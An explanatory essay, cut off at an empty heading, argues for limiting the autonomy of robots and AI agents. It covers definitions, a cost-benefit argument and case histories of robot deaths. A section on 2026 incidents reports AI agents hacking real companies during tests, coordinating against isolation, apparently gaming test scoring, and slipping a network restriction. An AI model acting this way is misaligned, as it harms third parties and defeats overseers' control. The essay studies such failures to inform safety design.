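# Limiting the autonomy of robots whose software can malfunction

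## Autonomy, malfunction and the argument for limits

Limiting the autonomy of a robot or AI agent means restricting what it may do without a person's approval, so that a software failure does less harm. People have argued for such limits on factory arms, driverless vehicles and weapons, and more recently on programs that buy, write and delete things on a user's behalf. The argument for limits is that the software controlling these machines can fail, and some failures injure or kill. The argument against them is that human supervisors fail too, and a reliable machine working alone can be safer than one supervised by a distracted person. Engineers, lawyers and AI researchers define the central terms of this debate differently, so the definitions have to come before the argument.

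### Robots and AI agents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes a vocabulary for robot engineers. ISO (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means that motors or other powered parts move it. A remote-controlled arm counts as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, apparently because a person makes its decisions. ISO (2025), a draft of the next edition that ISO lists as under enquiry with its members, keeps this definition.

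"AI agent" has no such agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two AI companies' definitions. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's are systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The vagueness causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give a workable definition: an AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there. The environment can be a web browser or a building. By this definition, a program that books flights is an agent but not a robot, a welding arm that repeats a fixed path is a robot but not an agent, and a robot with motors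 controlled by an AI model is both.

A hypothetical warehouse runs 500 identical robots, all with the same software. Each weighs 90 kg, has two arms and drives at 1.5 m/s, fetching boxes from shelves in aisles where people also walk. ISO calls such a machine a mobile manipulator, meaning an arm mounted on a platform that travels.

### Capability and authority

ISO treats autonomy as a robot's ability to perform its intended tasks from its own sensing, without human intervention. Feng and his co-authors treat it as a design decision about how far an agent operates without its user's involvement. Suppose the warehouse robot can restack a collapsed shelf unaided, but the owner makes it wait for the shift leader's agreement. It then has a good deal of autonomy in restacking under the ISO definition, but little under the other.

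The design sense of autonomy is the useful one for an argument about limits, because people choose limits. In this sense, autonomy is how much a machine decides and does without a person's approval after someone gives it a task. Capability is what the machine can do, and authority is what it may do without being asked.

In ordinary employment, an engineer may be able to shut down a production line but still need a manager's signature first. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to build a review procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent is able to do, which sets the upper limit on what it may do. They then choose its permitted level based on the possible impact of its actions, whether people can reverse them, and who answers for them. The five levels run from "hands on", where a person starts every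 task, to "mind off", where people write policies in advance and the agent acts within them. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company should redesign the application before deploying it. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to fall within the lowest three levels. They rated their own data-engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately set its permitted level lower.

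An agent can also be highly autonomous but able to affect almost nothing. Feng and colleagues imagine one that runs all day with nobody watching but can call only a calculator, and few people would worry about it.

Human approval of an action does not reduce the harm if the action turns out to be wrong. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system's design determines whether a human must approve an action, but whether it can be undone depends on the action itself. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can roll back, with an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process. In the warehouse, workers can move a misplaced box to the right shelf, but they cannot undo the toppling of a rack, even if a person approved the action that caused it.

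*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy, but that there is no agreed method of grading it. Many scales exist, including a five-level one from Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose building fully autonomous agents. The lack of a standard matters for regulation because a rule that doesn't distinguish degrees of autonomy treats a scripted workflow and an independent agent alike.

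### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. A banking app, for example, prepares a transfer but doesn't send it until the account holder confirms. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a driver using cruise control keeps a foot near the brake. With the human out of the loop, which is what full autonomy means, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time, as when a robot vacuum cleaner starts at noon in an empty flat.

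In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) study robots and AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. They regard the distinction between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop" as the crucial one. In the loop, human approval is part of the decision, while on the loop, the human can only override it. If the supervisor falls asleep, a machine that needs approval stops, but one that needs only watching carries on.

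A system can act so fast that people are as much out of the loop as if they were absent. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, where humans are too slow to act. They accept full automation there if the design has its own safeguards. An operator watching the grid's control screen cannot stop the action in time, so having someone watch does not establish that a human was on the loop.

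One machine can also combine arrangements. The warehouse robot might drive with a supervisor on the loop, wait for a person's approval before it lifts a heavy load over a walkway, and brake for an obstacle with no human involved. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* explains that European rules for autonomous mobile machinery allow for a supervisor who receives alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

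### Five sources of malfunction

A malfunction is behaviour that departs from what the people responsible intended. This is broader than everyday usage, in which a machine malfunctions only when something in it breaks. Sharma and Pursiainen use the word more narrowly, and argue that the most consequential weaknesses of AI in infrastructure come less from "outright malfunction" than from designs that fail to anticipate surprise. The broad definition covers both, which suits the argument for limits because either can hurt a person in the robot's path. The definition also does not require ill will in the machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about far larger harms, arguing that badly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation can produce dangerous behaviour without malevolence.

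The causes fall into five groups, here with the warehouse robot as the victim.

- Hardware fault. A brake wears out or a distance sensor clouds over, and the robot takes longer to stop than its software assumes.
- Programming defect. The specification is right and the code does not follow it. A programmer reverses a sign, say, and the robot turns towards an obstacle on its left when it should turn away.
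- Wrong specification. The code does exactly what the written requirements ask, and the requirements are wrong. They reward fast deliveries and omit to mention that robots must leave the fire exit clear.
- Error of a learned model. The robot recognises people with a model trained on images, and the model labels a crouching worker as a box. The designers knew that workers crouch. The model got it wrong anyway, and there is no faulty line of code for anyone to point to.
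- A situation nobody foresaw. A burst pipe floods an aisle, the water mirrors the ceiling lights, and neither the requirements nor the training images contain anything like it.

The boundaries are unclear, especially between the last two. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) explains why. Developers commonly score a model on examples held back from its training data, but the score predicts performance only if the setting where the model is used resembles that data, and often it does not. The problem is worse in more open settings. A cleaning robot in a park has to handle weather, seasons and uneven ground that the same robot would never encounter in an apartment. A warehouse is somewhere between the two.

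The sources of malfunction are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Better maintenance catches worn brakes but won't fix a missing requirement. Wrong specifications are particularly hard to catch because testers usually check a product against its specification. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that such errors pass every check made on the software itself, so someone has to review the requirement.

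The sources also differ in how many machines they affect at once. A worn brake normally affects one robot, although a bad batch of brakes can affect many. A reversed sign, a missing requirement or a blind spot in the image model is a shared fault, present in all 500 robots and set off in each by the same trigger. Tan and colleagues list the scale of deployment as a risk factor in its own right for a simpler reason: the maximum harm from a system that affects 42 people is lower than from one used worldwide.

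### Kinds of bound

A bound is a limit on what a machine may do. Six kinds cover most of what engineers and regulators use.

| Kind of bound | What it limits | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which jobs the machine may do | Fetch and carry boxes, nothing else |
| Place | Where it may move or act | Stay inside the marked aisles |
| Time | How long it may run before someone renews the task | Stop at the end of the shift |
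| Force | How hard it may push, how fast it may move, how much it may lift | Slow the arms when a person is near |
| Permission | Which actions need a person's agreement | Ask before lifting a load over a walkway |
| Self-modification | Whether it may change its own code, settings or limits | Run only software that the manufacturer has released |

Several of these limits already have legal or technical definitions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which the Council of the European Union adopted in 2023, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning roughly those that learn. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", which limits both task and place. The main body of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EU machinery regulation outlining quality of service requirements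 by council*. For force, the ISO draft defines a "reduced speed" function, which it sets at no more than 250 mm/s for robot arms. The permission limit, also known as an approval gate, is a point past which the machine may not continue until a person agrees.

Self-modification has its own row because a machine that can rewrite its other limits, such as its speed limit, is not reliably bound by them. ISO distinguishes the task program, which specifies the robot's job, from the control program, which defines its capabilities, and notes that normally only the manufacturer can modify the control program after installation. The Machinery Regulation similarly forbids the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the machine's learning phase. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* states that an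 outside body must assess any component in which machine learning performs a safety function.

A limit on a robot's autonomy is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. According to the ISO draft, a mobile robot's permitted area can depend on markers on floors and walls or on limits in the robot's internal map. If the malfunction is in the map, the limits in it may fail along with the navigation they were meant to restrain.

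### The argument in four premises

With these terms the case for limited autonomy has four premises.

1. Nobody can rule out a malfunction.
2. The harm from a malfunction grows with the time to correction, which runs from the start of the malfunction until a person or device ends it.
3. A person who is able to intervene shortens that time.
4. Keeping that ability costs less than the harm it prevents.

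The conclusion is that people should limit a machine's autonomy in proportion to the harm it could do.

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine malfunctions in an hour of work, and $H(t)$ the expected harm if correction takes time $t$. Write $t_1$ for the time to correction when a person can intervene, $t_0$ for the time when nobody can, and $c$ for the hourly cost of keeping the person able to do so. Human control is then worth having when

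$$p\,[H(t_0) - H(t_1)] > c.$$

Premise 1 makes $p$ greater than zero, premise 2 makes $H$ an increasing function, and premise 3 makes $t_1$ smaller than $t_0$. Together they guarantee that the left side is positive, but premise 4 is needed to establish that it is large. For the vacuum cleaner in the empty flat, the first three premises hold but the fourth fails, since no sensible household would pay someone to watch it.

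Premise 1 requires only that malfunction be possible, so it is compatible with a machine that almost never fails. The Machinery Regulation requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system not lead to a hazardous situation, which would make little sense if manufacturers could guarantee that no faults would occur. Premise 2 concerns damage potential, the harm a failing machine can do before it is corrected. A robot driving blindly at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m if someone stops it after two seconds and 15 m if nobody stops it for ten. If many robots share a fault, the relevant $H$ may be the harm they all do at once.

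Much depends on the word "able" in Premise 3. The law asks for something close to this ability when it requires that people can correct a self-evolving machine at all times. But people who have the right to intervene may lack the attention, information or time to do it. An automatic brake might also achieve a short $t_1$ without a supervisor, because the time to correction ends when a person *or device* ends the malfunction.

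Most of the opposing case concerns premise 4. The cost $c$ includes wages and delay, the harm supervisors cause by stopping or steering a machine that was behaving correctly, and the good that a faster unsupervised machine would have done. Ghanem favours some human control but takes this cost seriously. He cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which systems working under a rule that barred human involvement found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. He argues that other machines can supply many of the checks, leaving people to decide what the specification should require, answer for the outcome, and hold a last-resort power to halt the machine.

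"In proportion" is therefore essential to the conclusion. It rules out applying the same level of supervision to every machine, and it allows the human to be out of the loop where little can go wrong. Sharma and Pursiainen arrive at a similar allocation for infrastructure, with human approval for high-consequence decisions, supervision for steady operation, and full automation for tasks that are low-risk or too fast for people. When a task is both dangerous and too fast for people, the possible harm warrants tighter limits, but premise 3 fails because no person can shorten the time to correction. The limit then has to come from a bound on where the machine can operate or how much force it can use, or from a device that stops it automatically.

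## How robots and AI agents have caused harm so far

In most of the robot deaths that investigators have described in detail, a worker went close to a machine that was still powered on, often to deal with a fault, and the robot then made what seems to have been an ordinary movement. These deaths are less direct evidence than one might expect that failing software hurts people, which people who argue for limits assume. The record for AI agents is much shorter and differs in that the software itself chose actions nobody had asked for.

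### Robert Williams, Flat Rock, 1979

Robert Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey rack. An automated system built by Litton Industries moved them on and off the shelves using one-ton carts with mechanical arms.

On 25 January 1979, Williams climbed to the third level of the rack to fetch parts by hand. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, attributes this to a fault in the automated inventory system, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that the robot was too slow. One of the transfer vehicles, which were still running, struck him from behind and killed him instantly, and nobody found his body for half an hour. Posch writes that he was crushed, while the museum reports a blow to the head.

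The missing safeguard was a lock-out, a procedure that cuts a machine's power and keeps it off until everyone is clear. Litton later argued in court that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out was on. Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded the family $10 million against Litton, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford.

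The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that attempt. The lead opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989) describes the machine as "malfunctioning" but does not specify the malfunction. The dispute was about which company should pay, so the word is weak evidence about the cause. If the inventory account is right, a malfunction sent Williams into the rack, where a vehicle that was working normally killed him. Software could then have contributed to his death without causing any incorrect movement.

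### Kenji Urada, Akashi, 1981

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, went to check a faulty robot on 4 July 1981. The robot stood behind a safety fence that cut the power when opened. Urada jumped over the fence, so the power stayed on, and he apparently started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine and killed him.

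According to Posch, the robot was in manual mode, and Urada's colleagues, who were close enough to intervene, did not know that they could stop it by opening the fence. Investigators concluded that the workers were not familiar enough with the machines. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two robots.

Other accounts conflict with this one. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarises a Japanese death that is almost certainly Urada's. There, the repairman climbed the fence "while a robot was operational", which suggests that it was already running. Some newspapers reported that the robot stabbed him rather than crushed him, and one described an area marked "off limits" without mentioning a fence. In every account, he entered with the power on. He could have died as each account describes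 without a software error at that moment, although he was there because of a fault of some kind.

### The 1984 death and a common pattern

Sanderson and his co-authors investigated the best-documented early case themselves, for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US federal research institute. On 21 July 1984, a robot at a die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience. The robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and loaded them into a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. Safety rails with an interlocked gate surrounded the robot but left gaps of 81 cm and 48 cm at the ends.

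The operator got past the rails, possibly to clean scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The rear of the robot swung round and trapped him against a steel "safety pole" meant to stop the arm from moving erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because its program still had a movement to finish. The worker at the next machine heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers could not move the robot with its hand-held programming unit, and the director of manufacturing freed the operator with a unit from another robot. The operator died five days later.

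Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the main factor "may have been the victim's behavior", since he had been warned against going in, during training and by his co-workers. This explanation seems incomplete, because they also found that the rails had gaps a person could walk through and that the pole created the pinch point. They suggest programming the robot to reverse when it meets an obstruction, which might have saved him.

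This was a software malfunction only under the broad definition. The program had no known defect and ran as written, but nobody intended the robot to keep pushing against a man's chest. The fault was in the specification, which didn't cover what the robot should do when something blocked it.

Sanderson and his co-authors compared this death with four in Japan. They report that in all five cases, an experienced worker entered the robot's space to fix a perceived problem, breached a safety measure, and was hit from behind and crushed against other equipment. Five cases is a small sample, and one of the Japanese deaths doesn't fit the pattern perfectly, because a colleague started a welding robot while the victim was still within its reach.

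The death of Wanda Holbrook at a Michigan manufacturing plant may be an exception to the pattern. A robot struck her in the head while she was inspecting a malfunctioning section of machinery. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* reports her widower's allegation that the robot should never have been able to reach the place where she was standing. If that is true, the robot moved outside its permitted area, rather than Holbrook entering it. The allegation comes from a lawsuit, though, not from the findings of an investigation.

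### Deaths and injuries at work

The published count for the United States comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), another NIOSH study. Layne used a federal census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government records. He searched the census's short description of each death for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

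He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases (78 per cent), the description mentions a robot moving under its own power and making direct contact with the victim. Some of these robots may have been working as programmed, because a welding arm that repeats its usual path and hits a person who should not be there also moves under its own power.

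At least 24 of the deaths (59 per cent) happened during maintenance. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance for 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The share of deaths that happened during maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first half of the period to 73 per cent in the second. Layne warns against reading much into the rise, because the later descriptions are longer and more detailed. The maintenance figures are lower bounds, because less detailed descriptions may leave out that maintenance was under way.

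The number of robot-related deaths in the United States barely changed, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13. Meanwhile, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but we can't calculate a death rate by comparing American deaths with global installations.

Injury data from other countries also show many accidents outside routine production. Sanderson et al. cite a Swedish series of 36 robot accidents, 15 of which happened during repair, programming or setting up and 14 during normal operation. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43 per cent happened during maintenance, 11 per cent during installation or preparation, and 46 per cent while the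 robot was in operation. According to Lee, Shin and Lim, the accidents during operation also involved abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without stopping the machine properly.

They also assigned each accident a direct cause. They attributed 237 (64 per cent) to unsafe behaviour, including 148 cases of entering a dangerous place, and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. There is no category for software. The closest are "maloperation" (35 cases), which combines workers' errors with robots' malfunctions, and a category for breakdowns and faulty repairs (26 cases). If software caused all 61 of these accidents, which is very unlikely, it would account for about 17 per cent of the total. The other categories could also include some software failures.

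The coding also gives more weight to the last event before an accident. Williams's death would probably be coded as entry to a dangerous place, even if a faulty stock count had sent him there. Lee and colleagues do suggest reasons for the unsafe behaviour, namely heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Factory robots mostly stand behind fences, but some companies now want to put humanoids, which have legs and arms, among people. Makers of humanoids say they know of no one who has been seriously hurt or killed by one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in 2026. This is only partly reassuring, because the makers have an interest in saying so and humanoids are just starting to enter workplaces. Some of those already at work, such as the American company Agility's robots at a car-parts factory, operate inside a plexiglass cage.

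Humanoid robots have caused minor accidents. One kicked a small child during a show in Xinjiang, in western China, and another danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. Mint's report does not establish whether either robot was autonomous or remotely operated, which matters a good deal for the argument about limits. If an operator controlled the kick, the accident is evidence about operators and how close the audience stood. If the robot was replaying a fixed routine, the accident resembles the factory deaths, in which a person was in the way of a programmed movement. The accident would be evidence against giving learned software more freedom only if such software had chosen the movement.

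Engineers worry more about humanoid robots falling on people than kicking them. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and one that loses power can fall on whoever is beside it. This makes it harder to apply the remedy from the factory deaths, which was to cut the power before anyone went near. The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. An ISO expert panel is examining the problem and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

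### AI agents on other people's computers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities, but nobody had authorised them to attack a real company. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It then moved to contain them.

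METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If so, the malfunction resembles a wrong specification, because the agents were pursuing a good test result and the limits on them failed to keep them out of other people's computers.

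On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Code that one of the models had released ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests. The earliest tests took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure, so correcting the problem took at most that long and may have been much quicker. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

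OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites.

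The reported harm in these cases was intrusion rather than injury. The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during tests in which agents had been asked to practise hacking, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that books flights or edits documents would do anything similar. They are still better evidence for limiting autonomy than most of the factory deaths, because the software took the harmful action itself, without a worker having climbed over a fence. In the Hugging Face case, the software's owner did not know about the attack until a week after it had ended.

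### How often software was the cause

None of the factory deaths described here has been shown to result directly from a software defect. Holbrook's is the most likely case, but the link is only alleged. Failures of guarding or procedure are far more common. NIOSH and its state partners have investigated several robot deaths, including the one in 1984, and in all four that Layne describes, the robot was neither properly powered down nor locked out. In one of the others, a warehouse worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. In the Korean figures, unsafe behaviour was the direct cause of nearly two-thirds of injuries. A few years after Urada's death, the United Nations' International Labour Organization also attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

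These figures understate the role of malfunction in the broad sense, because workers are often near a robot to clear a jam or troubleshoot a machine that has stopped doing what they want. If robots were more reliable, fewer people would enter their path. Requiring approval before the robot moved would have done little to protect a man who nobody knew was inside. For these accidents, the useful limits were fences that a person could not easily cross and a power supply that stayed off.

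Poor records make software's share of accidents harder to estimate, and the estimates are probably too low. A witness can see that a robot started moving, but it takes an investigation to find out whether a sensor, a line of code or a colleague at the control panel started it. Most accidents in these counts have only a short description. Partly for this reason, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injury reports to the American workplace safety regulator, calls for more structured and detailed accounts.

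Records also miss some accidents entirely. Sanderson and his colleagues called the 1984 death the first publicly documented one in the United States, although a jury had already awarded Williams's family $10 million over his earlier death. Layne believes his keyword search missed some deaths. EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015, at least 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne's case-by-case check may explain some of the difference, but a gap that large shows how much the total depends on what the researcher counts as a robot accident.

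Death counts also omit people who were injured but survived. Researchers have only recently begun to fill that gap, for example with compensation records in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026). A count of American workplace deaths since 1992 also excludes some of the best-known failures of computer-controlled machines, including the Therac-25 radiation machine that overdosed patients, the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe. No comparable count exists for the AI agent incidents, which the public knows about largely because the companies involved disclosed them.

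## Fictional accidents and thought experiments as evidence

Investigators have not confirmed that a software defect directly caused any of the factory deaths they have described, so people who worry about that danger often argue from invented cases. These come from novels, films, ethics courses and, in one case, an air force officer's conference talk. An invented accident can't show how often such accidents happen, because its author chose to make it happen, but it can serve four other purposes.

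- It can show that a failure is possible, if every step in the story is one that real machines and people could take.
- It can refute a rule. "A robot should always obey" claims to cover every situation, so one situation in which obeying causes a disaster defeats it, even if that situation has never occurred.
- It can help to locate responsibility. An author can change one fact, keep the rest fixed and ask whether the same person still seems to be at fault. Nobody can rerun a real accident this way.
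- It can teach people what to look for.

These uses are mainly relevant to the first three premises of the argument for limits: malfunctions are possible, delay makes them worse, and people can shorten the delay. The fourth premise, that the benefits of human control outweigh its drawbacks, depends on how often machines fail.

### The Case of the Killer Robot

Richard Epstein's *The Case of the Killer Robot* is a teaching case in the form of seven newspaper articles, a journal article and a magazine interview. All the main characters are fictitious, and the Online Ethics Center's *Introduction and Cast of Characters* lists what each did.

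The opening article, Epstein's *Silicon Valley Programmer Indicted For Manslaughter*, reports a criminal charge against Randy Samuels, a programmer. A Robbie CX30 industrial robot had waved its arm violently and killed its operator, Bart Matthews. Samuels wrote the code responsible while working for the robot's maker, Silicon Techtronics. The project physicist had given him three handwritten formulas, one for each direction of the arm's movement, and Samuels misread the dots over the letters as bars. The prosecutor, Jane McMurdock, calls the sheet of formulas a "smoking gun", and a physics professor the newspaper consulted declares Samuels "guilty as hell".

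In physics, a dot over a variable means its rate of change, while a bar means its average. A simple controller, which is an illustration and not Epstein's own, shows why confusing them could send an arm out of control. Let $y$ be the arm's distance from its target, and let the controller accelerate the arm according to

$$\ddot y = -ky - b\dot y.$$

The first term pulls the arm towards the target. The second acts as a brake, because it opposes whatever movement the arm is making. Now replace $\dot y$ with $\bar y$, the arm's average position over the last $T$ seconds. This average lags behind the true position by about $T/2$, so $\bar y \approx y - \tfrac{T}{2}\dot y$, and the controller becomes

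$$\ddot y \approx -(k+b)\,y + \tfrac{bT}{2}\,\dot y.$$

The velocity term has changed sign. It now pushes the arm further in the direction it is already moving, so each swing is larger than the last.

The earlier documents describe a defect introduced by one programmer, but the later ones bring in other people. Ray Johnson, the head of the robotics division, badly needs a successful robot. To save money, the chief executive, Michael Waterson, put the project under Sam Reynolds, whose background is in data processing. Reynolds insists on the "waterfall" method, in which a team finishes each stage of development before starting the next, and the company fires a programmer who objects to it. A tester, Cindy Yardley, admits that she faked software tests to save her co-workers' jobs. Waterson also contributed generously to McMurdock's re-election campaign.

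In the Online Ethics Center's *The Killer Robot Interface*, Horace Gritty, a professor who specialises in user interfaces, makes the most direct case for a different culprit. He reconstructs the morning of 17 May 1992 from police photographs and the system log.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:22:30 | An error message appears in green, which everywhere else means that a process is running normally, and without the sound that accompanies every other error. Matthews does not notice it. |
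| 10:24:00 | The robot becomes violent enough for him to notice. |
| 10:24:05 | He sees the message but does not understand it. He tries the "emergency abort" menu, which requires six separate choices. Num Lock is on, so the cursor keys type numbers and none of his choices registers. |
| 10:24:45 | The robot sweeps towards the console, where he is cornered. At about this time he starts to look up the error in the manual. |
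| 10:25:00 | He tries the abort sequence again, and the robot strikes him. |

Two and a half minutes pass between the error message and the blow, and Matthews spends the last 55 seconds trying to stop the robot. This supports the second premise, since he would have lived if anything had stopped the robot a minute earlier. It does not support the third, because Matthews is on the loop and has every reason to intervene and a procedure for doing so, but not enough time for the procedure to work.

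Gritty concludes that the interface designer is guiltier than the programmer. Epstein gives readers reasons to distrust him too. Gritty is an interface specialist who blames the interface, and his footnotes cite his own books, one of them from a vanity press. He also contradicts the first article, in which the arm threw Matthews against a wall and crushed his skull. Gritty says the photographs show a decapitation.

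### How the order of the documents changes the verdict

A reader who has seen only the opening article will probably blame Samuels. Gritty's reconstruction makes the same coding mistake look like one Matthews could have survived, and Yardley's confession makes it look like one the company should have caught before it sold the robot. If Epstein had begun with the faked tests, many readers would probably have treated the misread formula as an ordinary slip of the kind testing is meant to find.

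The order has this effect because each document names a culprit before the reader knows who else could have prevented the death. A reader can correct for this by removing the contributing facts one at a time. Matthews would have lived without the misread formula. He probably also would have lived if the company had run honest tests, if the error message had made a noise, if a single key had stopped the robot, or if there had been a way out behind the console. His death therefore had at least five causes. Deciding who deserves blame also means judging what each person knew and what their job required of them, which Epstein leaves to the reader.

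The case also raises the question of when software is good enough to release. Johnson's "Ivory Snow" theory, named after a soap with the slogan "99 and 44/100 per cent pure", holds that nearly flawless software is good enough. He is right that nobody can promise perfection. But the percentage of correct code is a poor measure of safety, because it doesn't distinguish a misspelt menu from the few symbols Samuels got wrong in the formula that moves the arm.

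Ruth Witherspoon, who speaks for the committee defending Samuels, uses a better standard. She argues that Silicon Techtronics had a legal obligation to deliver a safe robot. This standard applies to the whole machine, including its controls. A robot with Samuels's bug and a working stop control would have come closer to meeting it than one with fewer bugs and the six-step menu. Either standard requires honest tests, though, and Yardley's confession means the company did not know how good its software was.

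### "Runaround" and the rule of obedience

A robot can also fail when its rules are sensible and its program follows them. Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) was the first story to state his Three Laws of Robotics explicitly. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two.

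In the story "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, but something near the pool could damage the robot. The order is weak, and Speedy's drive to protect itself is unusually strong. The blog post *I, Robot Part Three Runaround* (2012) quotes the engineers' explanation that the robot circles the pool at the distance where its drive to obey and its drive to protect itself balance.

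Suppose the danger at distance $r$ from the pool produces a drive to retreat, $D(r)$, which grows as the robot gets closer, and the order produces a constant drive to advance, $O$. The robot settles at the distance $r^*$ where $D(r^*) = O$, because the danger drives it back whenever it moves closer and the order draws it in again whenever it moves away. Nothing in the robot will end this, so the malfunction lasts until somebody intervenes. Powell does so by walking out into Mercury's lethal heat, according to the story's entry on Fandom, a site for fan-written encyclopedias. Because this endangers a human, the First Law overrides both drives, and Speedy comes to rescue him.

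Speedy gets stuck because its designers implemented the Laws as competing strengths, so a strong lower law can balance a weak higher one. As written, the Laws form a strict ranking, in which any order outweighs any amount of self-protection. A robot that followed this ranking would have walked up to the pool and perhaps been destroyed there. The story is a good counterexample to the idea that individually sensible rules must be safe together. It supports the first premise, since checking the code against the Laws one at a time might not have revealed the problem. It also supports the third, because a person ends the malfunction, though at the risk of his life.

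Other invented cases count against human control. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz describe three in their Scientific American article *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. A distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that the robot is still in the kitchen, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove. A prankster sends a care robot to buy a pizza, leaving the elderly woman it looks after asleep on a park bench. A man late for work orders his self-driving car to speed up on black ice, and it crashes.

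These examples refute the rule that a robot should do whatever a person tells it. They also limit the third premise, because in the car example the machine was behaving correctly and the passenger's intervention caused the accident.

Briggs and Scheutz went on to build robots that could refuse orders. Before obeying, each 58 cm tall humanoid checks whether it knows how to do the action and can do it now, whether the person's role obliges it to obey, and whether the action would break a norm or cause needless damage. When someone told a robot near the edge of a table to walk forward, it declined because its sonar detected nothing ahead to stand on. It walked off the edge once the person promised to catch it. As Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge, a malicious person could have made the same promise and let it fall.

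### ED-209 in the boardroom

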